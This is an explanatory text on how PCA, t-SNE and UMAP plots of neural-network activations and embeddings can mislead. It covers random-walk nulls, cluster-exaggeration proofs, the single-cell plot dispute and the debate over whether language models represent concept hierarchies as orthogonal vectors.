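Two researchers studying networks trained on modular addition encountered the artefact while using SGLD, a sampler that explores a network's possible weights by combining gradient steps with random noise. Their other measurements indicated that the sampler was unbiased, but when they plotted the first two principal components of its samples, they saw a curve. They concluded that the sampler must be biased in some hidden direction and warned colleagues. One of them later applied PCA to ordinary random walks and found similar curves.

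Plots of activations by layer can be misread in the same way. Researchers have interpreted PC1 as something that builds up steadily with depth, and PC2 as something that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. For the residual stream, a random walk is again a natural null model. A random walk with 33 points, one for the input and one for each of 32 layers, has 61 per cent of its variance in PC1 and 15 per cent in PC2, and its PC2 score reverses direction halfway through.

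Researchers who study stages of training reply that a turning point can still be meaningful. If training proceeds in stages, PC1 may track the model's development, and PC2 may turn near the midpoint of that development even when this is far from the middle training step. The argument has some empirical support but no complete proof. A study of transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt used turning points as evidence only where independent measures of the training agreed.

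That is a sensible standard, because the turn alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Even a turn far from the middle step is not enough, since uneven step lengths can move it. The independent measure should come from outside the PCA, such as a change in the network's errors or in the effect of removing a component.

### Testing on the other half of the series

Randomly reordering the recorded points, a common control for trajectories, does not work here because PCA would give the same points in the plot and only the line connecting them would change. Shuffling each coordinate separately across time changes the result, but it produces a null of unordered noise. A random walk has far more variance in PC1 than such noise, so it would test as highly significant.

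A better test is to fit PCA on the first half of the series and project the second half onto the same axes. Suppose a random walk takes 1,000 steps of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The first half spans about 20 units along PC1. The second half moves only about 0.2 units along any of the fitted axes, because its steps are nearly orthogonal to them, so in the plot it stays almost exactly where the first half ended.

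If PCA axes are fitted to the first half of a trajectory and the second half is projected onto them, a trajectory with a lasting direction would keep moving along those axes, and one that repeats a cycle would go round again. Swapping the halves gives a further check. The test is less informative if the process really changes direction halfway through, because the axes may not capture the new direction.

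The halves must come from different stretches of the series. Fitting on odd-numbered points and plotting even-numbered ones would reproduce the parabola, because neighbouring points share nearly all their steps. When the trajectory runs across layers, fitting on some prompts and plotting others can fail similarly. If every layer adds nearly the same average vector for all prompts, the new prompts will follow the same curve. That match shows that the path is reproducible, but its steps may still point in unrelated directions.

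### Comparing with a random walk of the same step lengths

A random-walk null shows how much of a result would appear if the steps had no consistent direction. It works as follows:

1. Measure the length of every step in the real trajectory.
2. Replace each step with a random one of the same length.
3. Add up the random steps to form a new trajectory, and run the same PCA on it.
4. Repeat this at least 200 times, and compare the real result with the range of results from the null.

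The data can be compared with random walks on PC1's share of the variance, when PC2 turns, or the number of components needed to reach 99 per cent of the variance. For a claim about timing, the random walks should keep the step lengths in their original order. If the real steps vary much more in some directions than others, the random steps should too. Otherwise, the null may spread over too many dimensions and make an ordinary walk look unusually low-dimensional. The half-series test can also use this null, because the second half of a random walk moves further along the fitted axes when there are fewer effective dimensions.

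In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) used a null of this kind to study how much text a single vector can hold. They optimised one input vector until a language model with fixed weights could reproduce the first token of a passage from it, then added one token at a time, adjusting the vector each time until the model could reproduce the longer text. The successive vectors form a trajectory. In the larger models, 30 to 100 components explained 99 per cent of its variance, although the vectors had 2,048 to 4,096 entries.

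To test whether so few components were surprising, Tarasov and colleagues generated random walks by shuffling the lengths of the real steps and giving each step a random direction. They compared these walks with the real data for four models, using about 50 book passages for each.

| Model | Average number of points | Components for 99%, real trajectory | Components for 99%, random walk | Ratio |
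|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 | 0.84 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 | 1.61 |

In the three smaller models, the real trajectories needed slightly fewer components than a random walk, so most of their apparent simplicity comes from adding up steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the trajectory needed 83 components, 61 per cent more than a random walk.

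The null for SmolLM2-1.7B, which uses the real step lengths, needs 40.6 components, whereas a random walk of 335 points with equal steps would need about 59. A null with equal steps would therefore have made the trajectory look more unusual than it is. But a few long steps do not explain the low count on their own. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the directions of the longest steps capture only 52 per cent of the variance, and it takes 225 of the 334 steps to reach 99 per cent.

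Tarasov and colleagues suggest that the Llama trajectory stays in one region before jumping to another, and that these jumps add new directions. For a second null, they shuffled the real steps and added them up again. In Llama, long steps tended to follow long ones and short steps short ones, with a correlation of 0.44 between successive step lengths, compared with about 0 in this null. The two smallest models showed no such pattern.

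This supports the idea of lingering and jumping, but it does not explain the extra dimensions. A weak pull towards a centre or independent noise in each vector would also raise the number of components. The paper treats the component count only as supporting evidence.

The number of components also depends heavily on the optimiser's settings. In a smaller test on ten passages, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 increased the number for Llama from 41 to 187. Only the runs at a learning rate of 0.1 have a matching random-walk null, so the conclusion about the large model may not hold at other rates.

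## Using t-SNE and UMAP without inventing clusters

A linear projection shows only the structure that lies along its axes. Two popular alternatives, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), place vectors in the plane so that neighbours in the original space stay close together, without requiring a choice of axes.

t-SNE and UMAP are good at showing groups. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by plotting 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a language model's 768-entry vector. The first two principal components captured 6.6 per cent of the variance and showed a fuzzy cloud, while t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. But both methods can draw wide gaps between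 groups that are barely separated in the original space, and they can make random variation look like structure.

### How t-SNE works

t-SNE takes five steps:

1. For each point i, give every other point j the weight exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²), then divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust σᵢ separately for each point until the weights reach a chosen perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of their entropy. Since k equal weights have a perplexity of k, this number is roughly how many neighbours count.
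3. Add the weight that i gives j to the weight that j gives i, and divide by 2n, where n is the number of points. The result, Pᵢⱼ, adds up to 1 over all pairs.
4. Give each pair in the plane the weight 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance between the two plotted points, and divide by the sum over all pairs. The result is Qᵢⱼ.
5. Move the plotted points to reduce the loss, Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ).

Suppose a point has three others at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5, and 2σ² = 1. The weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the perplexity is 1.9, so the point has about two effective neighbours.

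The loss is highest when neighbours (large P) end up far apart in the plane (small Q). *FUnc-SNE* (Lambert, Couplet and colleagues, 2024) explains that each optimisation step acts like a set of forces. Two points attract each other if P is larger than Q and repel each other if Q is larger.

The two weight formulas differ to stop points from crowding together, but the difference also widens gaps. If we ignore the division by the sums, a pair one σ apart has a weight of 0.61, which corresponds to a distance of 0.8 in the plane. A pair three σ apart has a weight of 0.011, which corresponds to a distance of 9.4, so a threefold difference in distance becomes nearly twelvefold.

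The loss has many local minima, so the final plot depends on where the points start. Most implementations also strengthen the attraction during the first part of the run, a phase called early exaggeration, so that groups gather before they spread out.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP first finds each point's nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and joins the point to them in a graph. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from the distance to each neighbour before computing a weight, so the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. It then lays out the graph in the plane. Joined points attract each other, and each point is repelled by a small random sample of the others, which is much faster than computing every repulsion.

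According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main practical difference between t-SNE and UMAP is that UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters more compact. In the Wikipedia plots, UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE divided the topic of countries into individual countries. The number of clusters in a plot therefore depends partly on the method.

Kobak and Linderman, in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, found that t-SNE and UMAP preserve the overall arrangement of the data about equally well when both start from an informative layout, such as the first two principal components, instead of random positions. UMAP nevertheless has a reputation for preserving it better.

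### What can be read from a plot

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to its spread in the original data. Suppose two distant clusters have the same number of points, but one is ten times as spread out. t-SNE chooses a σ ten times as large for the points in the wider cluster, so the weights within the two clusters are the same and the clusters look equally large in the plot.

t-SNE and UMAP can split continuous data into separate pieces. Lambert and colleagues sampled points from an S-shaped sheet, with ten times as many points in the top half as in the bottom. t-SNE shrank the sparse half and, at some settings, detached it from the dense half. In de Bodt and colleagues' plots of 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, two methods designed for continuous data showed a path through developmental time, whereas UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters. A continuous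 trajectory of activation vectors could likewise look like a series of distinct stages.

| Feature of the plot | What determines it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two points close together | Mostly the neighbour weights | The inputs are probably similar, though they may not be nearest neighbours |
| Size and density of a cluster | Largely the number of points | Nothing about how varied the cluster is |
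| Width of a gap | The weight formulas and the strength of attraction | The groups share few neighbours, but may differ only slightly in distance |
| Distance between separate clusters | Largely the starting layout | Little, unless distances in the original space agree |
| A break in a path | Perplexity and uneven sampling, as well as real gaps | A reason to check for a gap in the original space |
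| Horizontal and vertical position | Arbitrary orientation | Nothing |

### Strong and weak clusters can give the same plot

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) bases its main proof on the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the normalised weights in t-SNE's first step. The addition multiplies every weight by exp(−C/2σ²), and dividing by the sum of the weights cancels this factor.

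Adding the same constant to all squared distances leaves the t-SNE output unchanged. In the example above, adding 100 turns the squared distances 1, 2 and 5 into 101, 102 and 105. The farthest point was 2.24 times as far away as the nearest and is now 1.02 times as far. But the weights are still 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the later steps use nothing else from the original data.

Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score to measure how well separated clusters are. If a is a point's mean distance to its own cluster and b is its mean distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It is 1 for perfect clusters and about 0 when there is no separation. For a = 1 and b = 3, the score is 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances gives a = 10.05 and b = 10.44, and the score drops to 0.04.

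For any clustered dataset, there is provably an "impostor" dataset with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE outputs at every perplexity. Even a t-SNE plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data whose score is almost 0.

They demonstrated this on a standard single-cell dataset of 2,638 cells in 50 dimensions. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and constructed an impostor dataset with the resulting distances. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable, although the impostor's points were nearly equidistant. UMAP also produced the same clusters for both, but in different positions.

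Many researchers reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact equivalence. But in a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots after this step.

The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours as before. The result therefore shows that you cannot tell from a plot how strong the clusters are, but it does not show that the clusters are imaginary.

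A second result is more serious for unclustered data. Bergam and colleagues prove that any plot t-SNE can produce can also come from points that are arbitrarily close to equidistant. When they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1 per cent, different changes produced strikingly different plots. UMAP was just as unstable on the same points.

### Why activation vectors are exposed

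Distances between high-dimensional vectors tend to be nearly equal. For Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distances is 2.2 per cent of their mean, which is larger than the changes in that experiment. Bergam and colleagues chose their changes to produce particular plots, and random variation would seldom produce plots as neat. But a plot of high-dimensional vectors still depends on differences of this size.

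Noise can also add the constant. If each vector contains independent noise of norm b, that noise is nearly orthogonal to the signal and to the noise in other vectors, so it adds about 2b² to every squared distance.

Suppose two clusters of a few hundred vectors each have centres 20 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. Two vectors from the same cluster are typically 90.5 apart, and two from different clusters are typically 92.7 apart, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.02. Yet nearly all of a vector's 30 nearest neighbours come from its own cluster, so t-SNE should draw two separate groups.

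These clusters are real, because they are 20 standard deviations apart along the line between their centres. Ignoring a constant therefore helps reveal clusters hidden by noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But a plot with two separate clusters is evidence only that the groups differ in some direction, not that the network places them far apart relative to the variation within each group.

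### One added point, and outliers that disappear

A single extra vector can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, points in the same cluster are about 63 apart but only about 45 from their cluster's centre. When the two centres are reasonably close, a point at the overall mean is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It takes up so much of the weight that little is left for pairs within a cluster. Bergam and colleagues prove that this can make clustered and unclustered data indistinguishable at a perplexity of 1. At ordinary settings, the evidence comes from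 experiments with up to 5,000 points. A single such point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters.

The same weakness appeared in language-model data. Adding 220 points to the RoBERTa vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics halved the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot. Each added point was made by averaging a cluster mean with random articles. A researcher who adds class means as landmarks could accidentally distort a plot in a similar way. It is safer to run t-SNE without the means and then mark the average plotted position of each class.

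t-SNE also hides extreme outliers. However far a point is from the others, the weights it assigns to them still add up to 1, so some of them attract it. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large plot, the gap between an outlier and the other points cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of those points (or 3.3 units, if the diameter is below 1). In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

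Adding 1,100 extreme outliers to the BBC articles did not disturb the clusters. UMAP also hid outliers, often deep inside clusters. The first token of a text could therefore appear beside ordinary tokens despite its very large norm. A plot that shows no outliers is not evidence that the data has none.

### No flat plot can keep every neighbourhood

Some of these errors are unavoidable in two dimensions. Suppose a plot must place neighbours less than r apart and all other pairs at least r apart. A point can then have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of one another, so no plot can correctly show a point with six. High-dimensional data can easily contain such points. The mean in the previous example is close to hundreds of vectors that are far from one another.

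Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, generalise this argument. They describe a dataset by a graph that joins each point to its neighbours, and ask how many dimensions are needed to keep neighbours close and other pairs apart. For almost all graphs with n points, the number grows in proportion to log n, even when neighbour and non-neighbour distances are allowed to overlap somewhat. It grows nearly as fast for graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. Graphs with clear clusters also typically need more dimensions as n grows, so no fixed number is enough for all dataset sizes.

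"Almost all" here refers to graphs chosen at random. Activation vectors have structure, so their graphs may be easier to draw. The general bound also grows slowly. If no overlap is allowed, the explicit formula rules out the plane only above about a million points. Ordinary Euclidean space is much more restrictive. Snoeck and colleagues cite a 1989 result that most graphs with n points, where n is at least 37, need at least n/15 dimensions for an exact drawing. For 1,000 points, that is at least 67 dimensions.

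Projection can also distort very simple data. preLights' *A novel metric reveals previously unrecognized distortion in dimensionality reduction* describes a test on points from the surface of a sphere. Every method tested gave most points very different neighbours in two dimensions, and sampling more points made the result worse.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

The sharpest debate about these plots is in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell to look for cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that t-SNE and UMAP distort data so much that they are counterproductive even for exploring it.

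They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reducing the data to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the correlation between the rankings in the plot and in the original data was at most 0.4. Finally, they chose small groups of cells that were all equally far apart. In the plots, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within such a group rose by a factor of 4 to 200.

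Chari and Pachter's most famous argument uses Picasso, a neural network that they trained to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. They scored each plot on how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant scored as well as or better than the t-SNE and UMAP plots, which they took as a sign that those plots are arbitrary too.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion, because both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve. They instead checked how often a cell's neighbours in the plot were of the same type. This was above 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP on every dataset, and below 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. They also checked how many of a cell's ten neighbours in the original data were still its neighbours in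 the plot. This was over 15 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP, and under 5 per cent for the other two. No method reached 40 per cent, so the exact neighbours were usually wrong even when the cell type was right.

The cell types in these datasets came from clustering, which could favour methods that show clusters. To rule this out, Lause and colleagues simulated cells with known types and got the same result. This convincingly answers the elephant argument, because a plot in which nine out of ten neighbours are of the right type is not arbitrary.

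Lause and colleagues also found that cell types had a much higher silhouette score in t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original gene data. They take this as a sign that distances in the original space are a poor guide, while Bergam and colleagues' proofs suggest that the plots exaggerate the separation. Both can be true, because clusters can be easy to tell apart in one direction yet barely differ in overall distance, as the clusters with a silhouette score of 0.02 do.

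The remaining disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that distances in the plots are unreliable and advise against using the plots for quantitative analysis. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses that researchers then test in the original data, whereas Chari and Pachter would avoid the plots even for that. For activation vectors, the evidence favours Lause and colleagues' position, as long as researchers do test the hypotheses.

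### How published plots go wrong

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) counted citations of projection methods in 21,249 papers and closely examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use of a plot was to compare clusters, which 46 of the 71 papers did. Authors often treated visible separation as confirmation of a hypothesis rather than as a reason to test one.

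Cashman and colleagues found that authors commonly interpreted distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve them. Some labelled the axes of UMAP plots as if they had meaning, or divided a plot into quadrants and treated each as a group. Others ran significance tests on the reduced coordinates. Papers usually named their software but not settings such as perplexity, so readers could not tell whether the authors had tried several values and kept the most attractive plot.

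The All of Us programme, which aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States, published a UMAP plot of genomes coloured by self-reported race. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) describe the public criticism that followed in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. The well-separated clusters seemed to imply that race is biologically determined, and the figure included no warning that the separation might come from UMAP.

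De Bodt and colleagues plotted 3,450 other genomes from 26 populations. PCA showed a more continuous pattern, with many people from Central and South America lying between the groups they were recently descended from. t-SNE and UMAP showed separate clusters. A child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one of these clusters instead of between them, so the plot can hide evidence that the groups are not distinct.

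### Checking a plot

The simplest check is to repeat the plot with different random seeds. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. The plots were much more stable for some datasets than for others. For one dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. Rotating and scaling the plots to match, then taking the median position of each point, brought out the clusters in the original data.

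A projection can also be stable while fitting noise. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian. The plots were almost identical, but all of them showed dense and sparse patches that the Gaussian does not have. This probably happens because a new seed leaves the data unchanged, so the same chance neighbours attract one another in every run.

Changing the data slightly before each run exposes this problem. Adding noise of 1 or 5 per cent and then taking the median reduced the false patches without much effect on standard quality scores. More noise tended to blur local detail but improve some measures of overall structure. Leaving out a random part of the data each time is an alternative when noise makes no sense, as with yes-or-no variables. Colouring each point by how far it moves between runs, or drawing an ellipse around its range of positions,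 shows readers which parts of the plot are unreliable.

Analysts should also vary the perplexity in t-SNE and the neighbour count in UMAP. A cluster that appears at only one setting needs better evidence than the plot. They should run every version on null data as well, such as Gaussian vectors with the same number of points and the same covariance as the activations. If several people can't pick out the real plot from a set of null plots, its clusters are not evidence of structure.

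Neighbour scores need a baseline as well. A random layout of 10,000 points keeps, on average, 0.1 per cent of each point's ten nearest neighbours, so a plot that keeps 15 per cent is far better than chance but still loses most of them. Open Problems, a public benchmark for single-cell methods, rescales each quality score so that the worst control gets 0 and the best gets 1, which makes it easier to interpret than a raw score.

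When a plot fails to show expected groups, the problem may be in the neighbour graph or in the drawing step. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) test the graph before drawing anything. Their precision score is the share of a point's neighbour weight that goes to points with the same label. For example, if two neighbours with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 share the point's label and a third with weight 0.2 does not, the precision is 0.8. Their recall score measures how many points with the same label are connected to the point. Groups missing from the graph can appear in the plot only by accident. If the groups are in the graph but not in the plot, the drawing step has lost them.

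Finally, the researcher should test any cluster in the original space, but an ordinary significance test is not enough. Suppose we cut a single Gaussian cloud in half through its centre. Perpendicular to the cut, the means of the two halves are 2.6 within-half standard deviations apart, although there is only one cluster. New data would not expose the mistake, because the same cut would separate the new points just as well.

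As with fitted axes, a fair test runs null data through the whole procedure, including the choice of clusters. The clusters are supported only if they are further apart than those found in the null data. Labels that weren't used to make the plot, such as the topic of each prompt, provide another test. If they match the clusters better than shuffled labels do, the clusters reflect something about the inputs, regardless of how wide the gaps between them are.

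## Random embeddings as a control: the dispute over concept hierarchies

Random data can reproduce a result for several reasons at once, and a single control seldom rules them all out. One example is a dispute over how language models represent categories such as "animal" and "mammal", in which the researchers answered their critics with new controls and later studies added more.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that broad and narrow concepts are orthogonal in a specific way, and that the members of a category form a simplex. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that made-up categories and untrained models show the same geometry.

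### Whitening and the causal inner product

Park and colleagues studied the unembedding matrix at the end of a language model, which holds one vector for each token. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of each token's unembedding vector with a context vector, the final-layer activation vector for the text so far. It then converts these dot products into probabilities.

As in the recommender systems discussed earlier, the predictions depend only on dot products between context and unembedding vectors, so they don't fix the angles between unembedding vectors. Suppose the unembedding vectors have mean zero and two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Two tokens at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Before whitening, the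 context vector (2, 3) gives the tokens scores of 23 and 17. If we multiply its coordinates by 10 and 1 to compensate for the whitening, it becomes (20, 3) and the scores are still 23 and 17.

For correlated coordinates, the general formula is

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ),

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix over the vocabulary.

Many ways of measuring angles fit the same model, so Park and colleagues need a reason to choose one. They use a causal inner product, which makes two concepts orthogonal if a text can vary in either one without changing the other. For example, language and gender are orthogonal because a sentence about a man or a woman can be in English or French. They estimate this inner product by whitening the unembedding vectors and taking ordinary dot products.

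### The claim about hierarchies

If a vector represents "animal", adding it to the context vector should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "eagle". Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, a parent concept's vector p and a child concept's vector c satisfy

p · (c − p) = 0.

The child's vector is the parent's vector plus a part orthogonal to it. If "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 3, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 3). The animal and mammal vectors are not orthogonal, since their cosine is 0.55.

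The claim about simplices is weaker than it may sound because Park and colleagues do not require equal sides. Any three concept vectors form a simplex unless they lie on one line, and any four do unless they lie in one plane.

To test the theory, they took 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each concept was a set of at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B, whose unembedding vectors have 2,048 entries. They estimated each concept's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the vectors of the concept's words have a large average and a small spread. The result is similar to the average of the words' whitened vectors. The cosine between p and c − p was close to 0 for most concepts, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

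### The same pictures from nonsense

The critics ran the original code with three substitutions. First, they replaced the animal categories with six groups of emotion words, such as joy and sadness. Second, they used five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. Third, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random one.

All three gave plots like the originals. Joy words spread around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values there. Simplices appeared for the nonsense categories, and also for animal categories in the random matrix.

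The plots were a poor test because their axes came from the same words they displayed. A reader of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that every mammal word also helps to determine the animal axis, so mammal words score high on both axes whatever their vectors are. The same holds for a nonsense category and the union of all nonsense categories. The reader added that the plotting code seems to remove the animal component from the mammal axis, which would make the axes orthogonal by construction.

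### The critics' two arguments

The critics mainly argue that whitening makes vectors as orthogonal as the number of dimensions allows. The distances between the points (3, 4), (6, 8) and (12, 9) from the earlier examples are 5, 6.1 and 10.3. Whitening turns these points into an equilateral triangle with sides of 2.45, as it does with any three points in a plane that are not on one line. In general, whitening turns n points that span n − 1 dimensions into a regular simplex, erasing all information about which points were close together.

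In that situation, any hierarchy passes the test. The critics imagine a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other letters "rubes", and they define a narrower category, "lant", that contains only a. If the whitened letters are orthogonal unit vectors and each concept's vector is the average of its members, "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting "blegg" from "lant" gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), which is orthogonal to "blegg", as the theory requires.

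Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all orthogonal. The critics reply that most pairs will still be nearly orthogonal, as random vectors are. This part of the argument is weaker, because whitening constrains only the average over pairs. If all whitened vectors have the same norm, their mean squared cosine is 1/2,048, or 0.00049, the same as for random directions. But a token could have a cosine of 0.5 with one in every thousand others, and these 256 tokens would add only 0.00025 to that mean. Related words can therefore stay similar after whitening.

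The critics also argue that even made-up concepts will look like separate corners because, as explained earlier, a random point in high dimensions is practically never a weighted average of a modest number of others.

### Random parents, shuffled words and split samples

Park replied that the emotion plot could not support its caption, which stated that sadness is orthogonal to the difference between sadness and joy. The critics had plotted joy words on axes for sadness and for all emotions, without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the vectors for sadness and joy, and of 0.68 between sadness and their difference. A cosine of 0.22 is far above chance in 2,048 dimensions, so the two vectors are neither orthogonal nor opposite. A positive cosine is plausible because both concepts are emotions and their words appear in similar texts.

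Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The revised paper added three and applied each to the cosine between p and c − p.

When the random-parent baseline replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine is far below zero. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) explains why. For two vectors p and c of equal norm with cosine ρ, the cosine between p and c − p is −√((1 − ρ)/2), which is −0.71 if p and c are orthogonal. If all concept vectors were unrelated, the test would therefore give about −0.71, not 0. This rules out the simplest version of the critics' explanation, but not the version in the six-letter example, where the child's words are also the parent's words.

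The shuffled baseline controls for shared words by assigning the unembedding vectors to tokens at random. A child concept might then contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Shuffling removes the real hierarchical meaning, but the cosine is still close to 0.

Park and colleagues derive this result from averages. Suppose the child has n words, the parent has N words including those n, and all word vectors are orthogonal with squared norm d. Let c and p be the averages of the child's and parent's word vectors. The squared norm of p is d/N. Each of the n shared words contributes d/(nN) to c · p, so c · p is also d/N. Therefore p · c − p · p is zero, and shared membership alone produces the predicted orthogonality.

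To break that link, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from a random 70 per cent of its words, drawn independently for child and parent, so only about half of the child's words are in both samples. The dot product of c and p is still d/N by the same calculation, but the squared norm of p rises to d/(0.7N), so the cosine becomes negative.

| Child's share of the parent's words | Expected cosine for shuffled vectors, all words | Expected cosine, independent 70% samples |
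|---|---|---|
| One half | 0 | −0.24 |
| One quarter | 0 | −0.16 |
| One tenth | 0 | −0.10 |

In the experiment, the cosines of the shuffled vectors also moved clearly below zero, while those of Gemma's original vectors stayed close to zero. Shuffling does not change the mean or covariance of the vectors, so the shuffled vectors were whitened too. So whitening, high dimensions and shared membership together are not enough to explain the result on split samples.

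### Which claims survive

The claim that categories form simplices is true but carries almost no information about the model, since any few vectors in general position form a simplex. The size of the simplex is more informative. One reader repeated the critics' experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. We should expect this if animal words resemble one another. The average of 100 unrelated whitened vectors has a norm of about √(2,048/100) = 4.5, while the average of 100 with a mean cosine of 0.1 with one another has a norm of about 15. Park also accepts in the reply that individual words are somewhat scattered, whereas in the theory they lie exactly at the corners.

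The best evidence that concepts have vectors of their own comes from words that Park and colleagues left out when estimating a concept's vector. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0, but with shuffled vectors the held-out members fell to about 0. Sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors in the original data but nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling. Neither whitening nor shared membership can explain these differences.

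Their intervention results are less convincing. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the context vector changed the score difference between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and the difference between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. But these were the same words that had determined the direction. For two nonsense categories of 100 words each, noise alone would change the difference between the categories by about √(2 × 2,048/100) = 6.4, and the difference between subgroups of either one by about 0. Measuring the effect on held-out words would be a much better test.

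**Hierarchy appears as orthogonality.** In Gemma's unembedding vectors, a parent concept's vector p stays nearly orthogonal to c − p, where c is the child's vector, under the split-sample control. But this pattern can appear without a hierarchy. Suppose a parent has 200 words, any two of which have a cosine of 0.1, and the child is a random 50 of them. With independent 70 per cent samples, the expected cosine between p and c − p is −0.04, compared with −0.16 for shuffled vectors. The first cosine is close to 0 because all the parent's words share a component. A stricter control would keep each parent's words and shuffle them among its children. If the cosines stayed near 0, the result would not depend on how the model divides animals into mammals and birds.

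The pattern also may not extend beyond unembedding vectors. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* applied the same kind of estimator to activation vectors for texts about mathematical structures, using two Qwen models trained for reasoning. Across 120 pairs of concepts and their ancestors, the average cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, against −0.70 for random unrelated concepts. By this measure, a concept and its ancestor were almost as unrelated as a random pair. The concepts, models and type of vector all differed from those in the original study, so this was not an exact replication. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also notes that the original method handles only concepts whose members are single tokens. That method therefore cannot test whether "Babe Ruth" falls under "baseball player".

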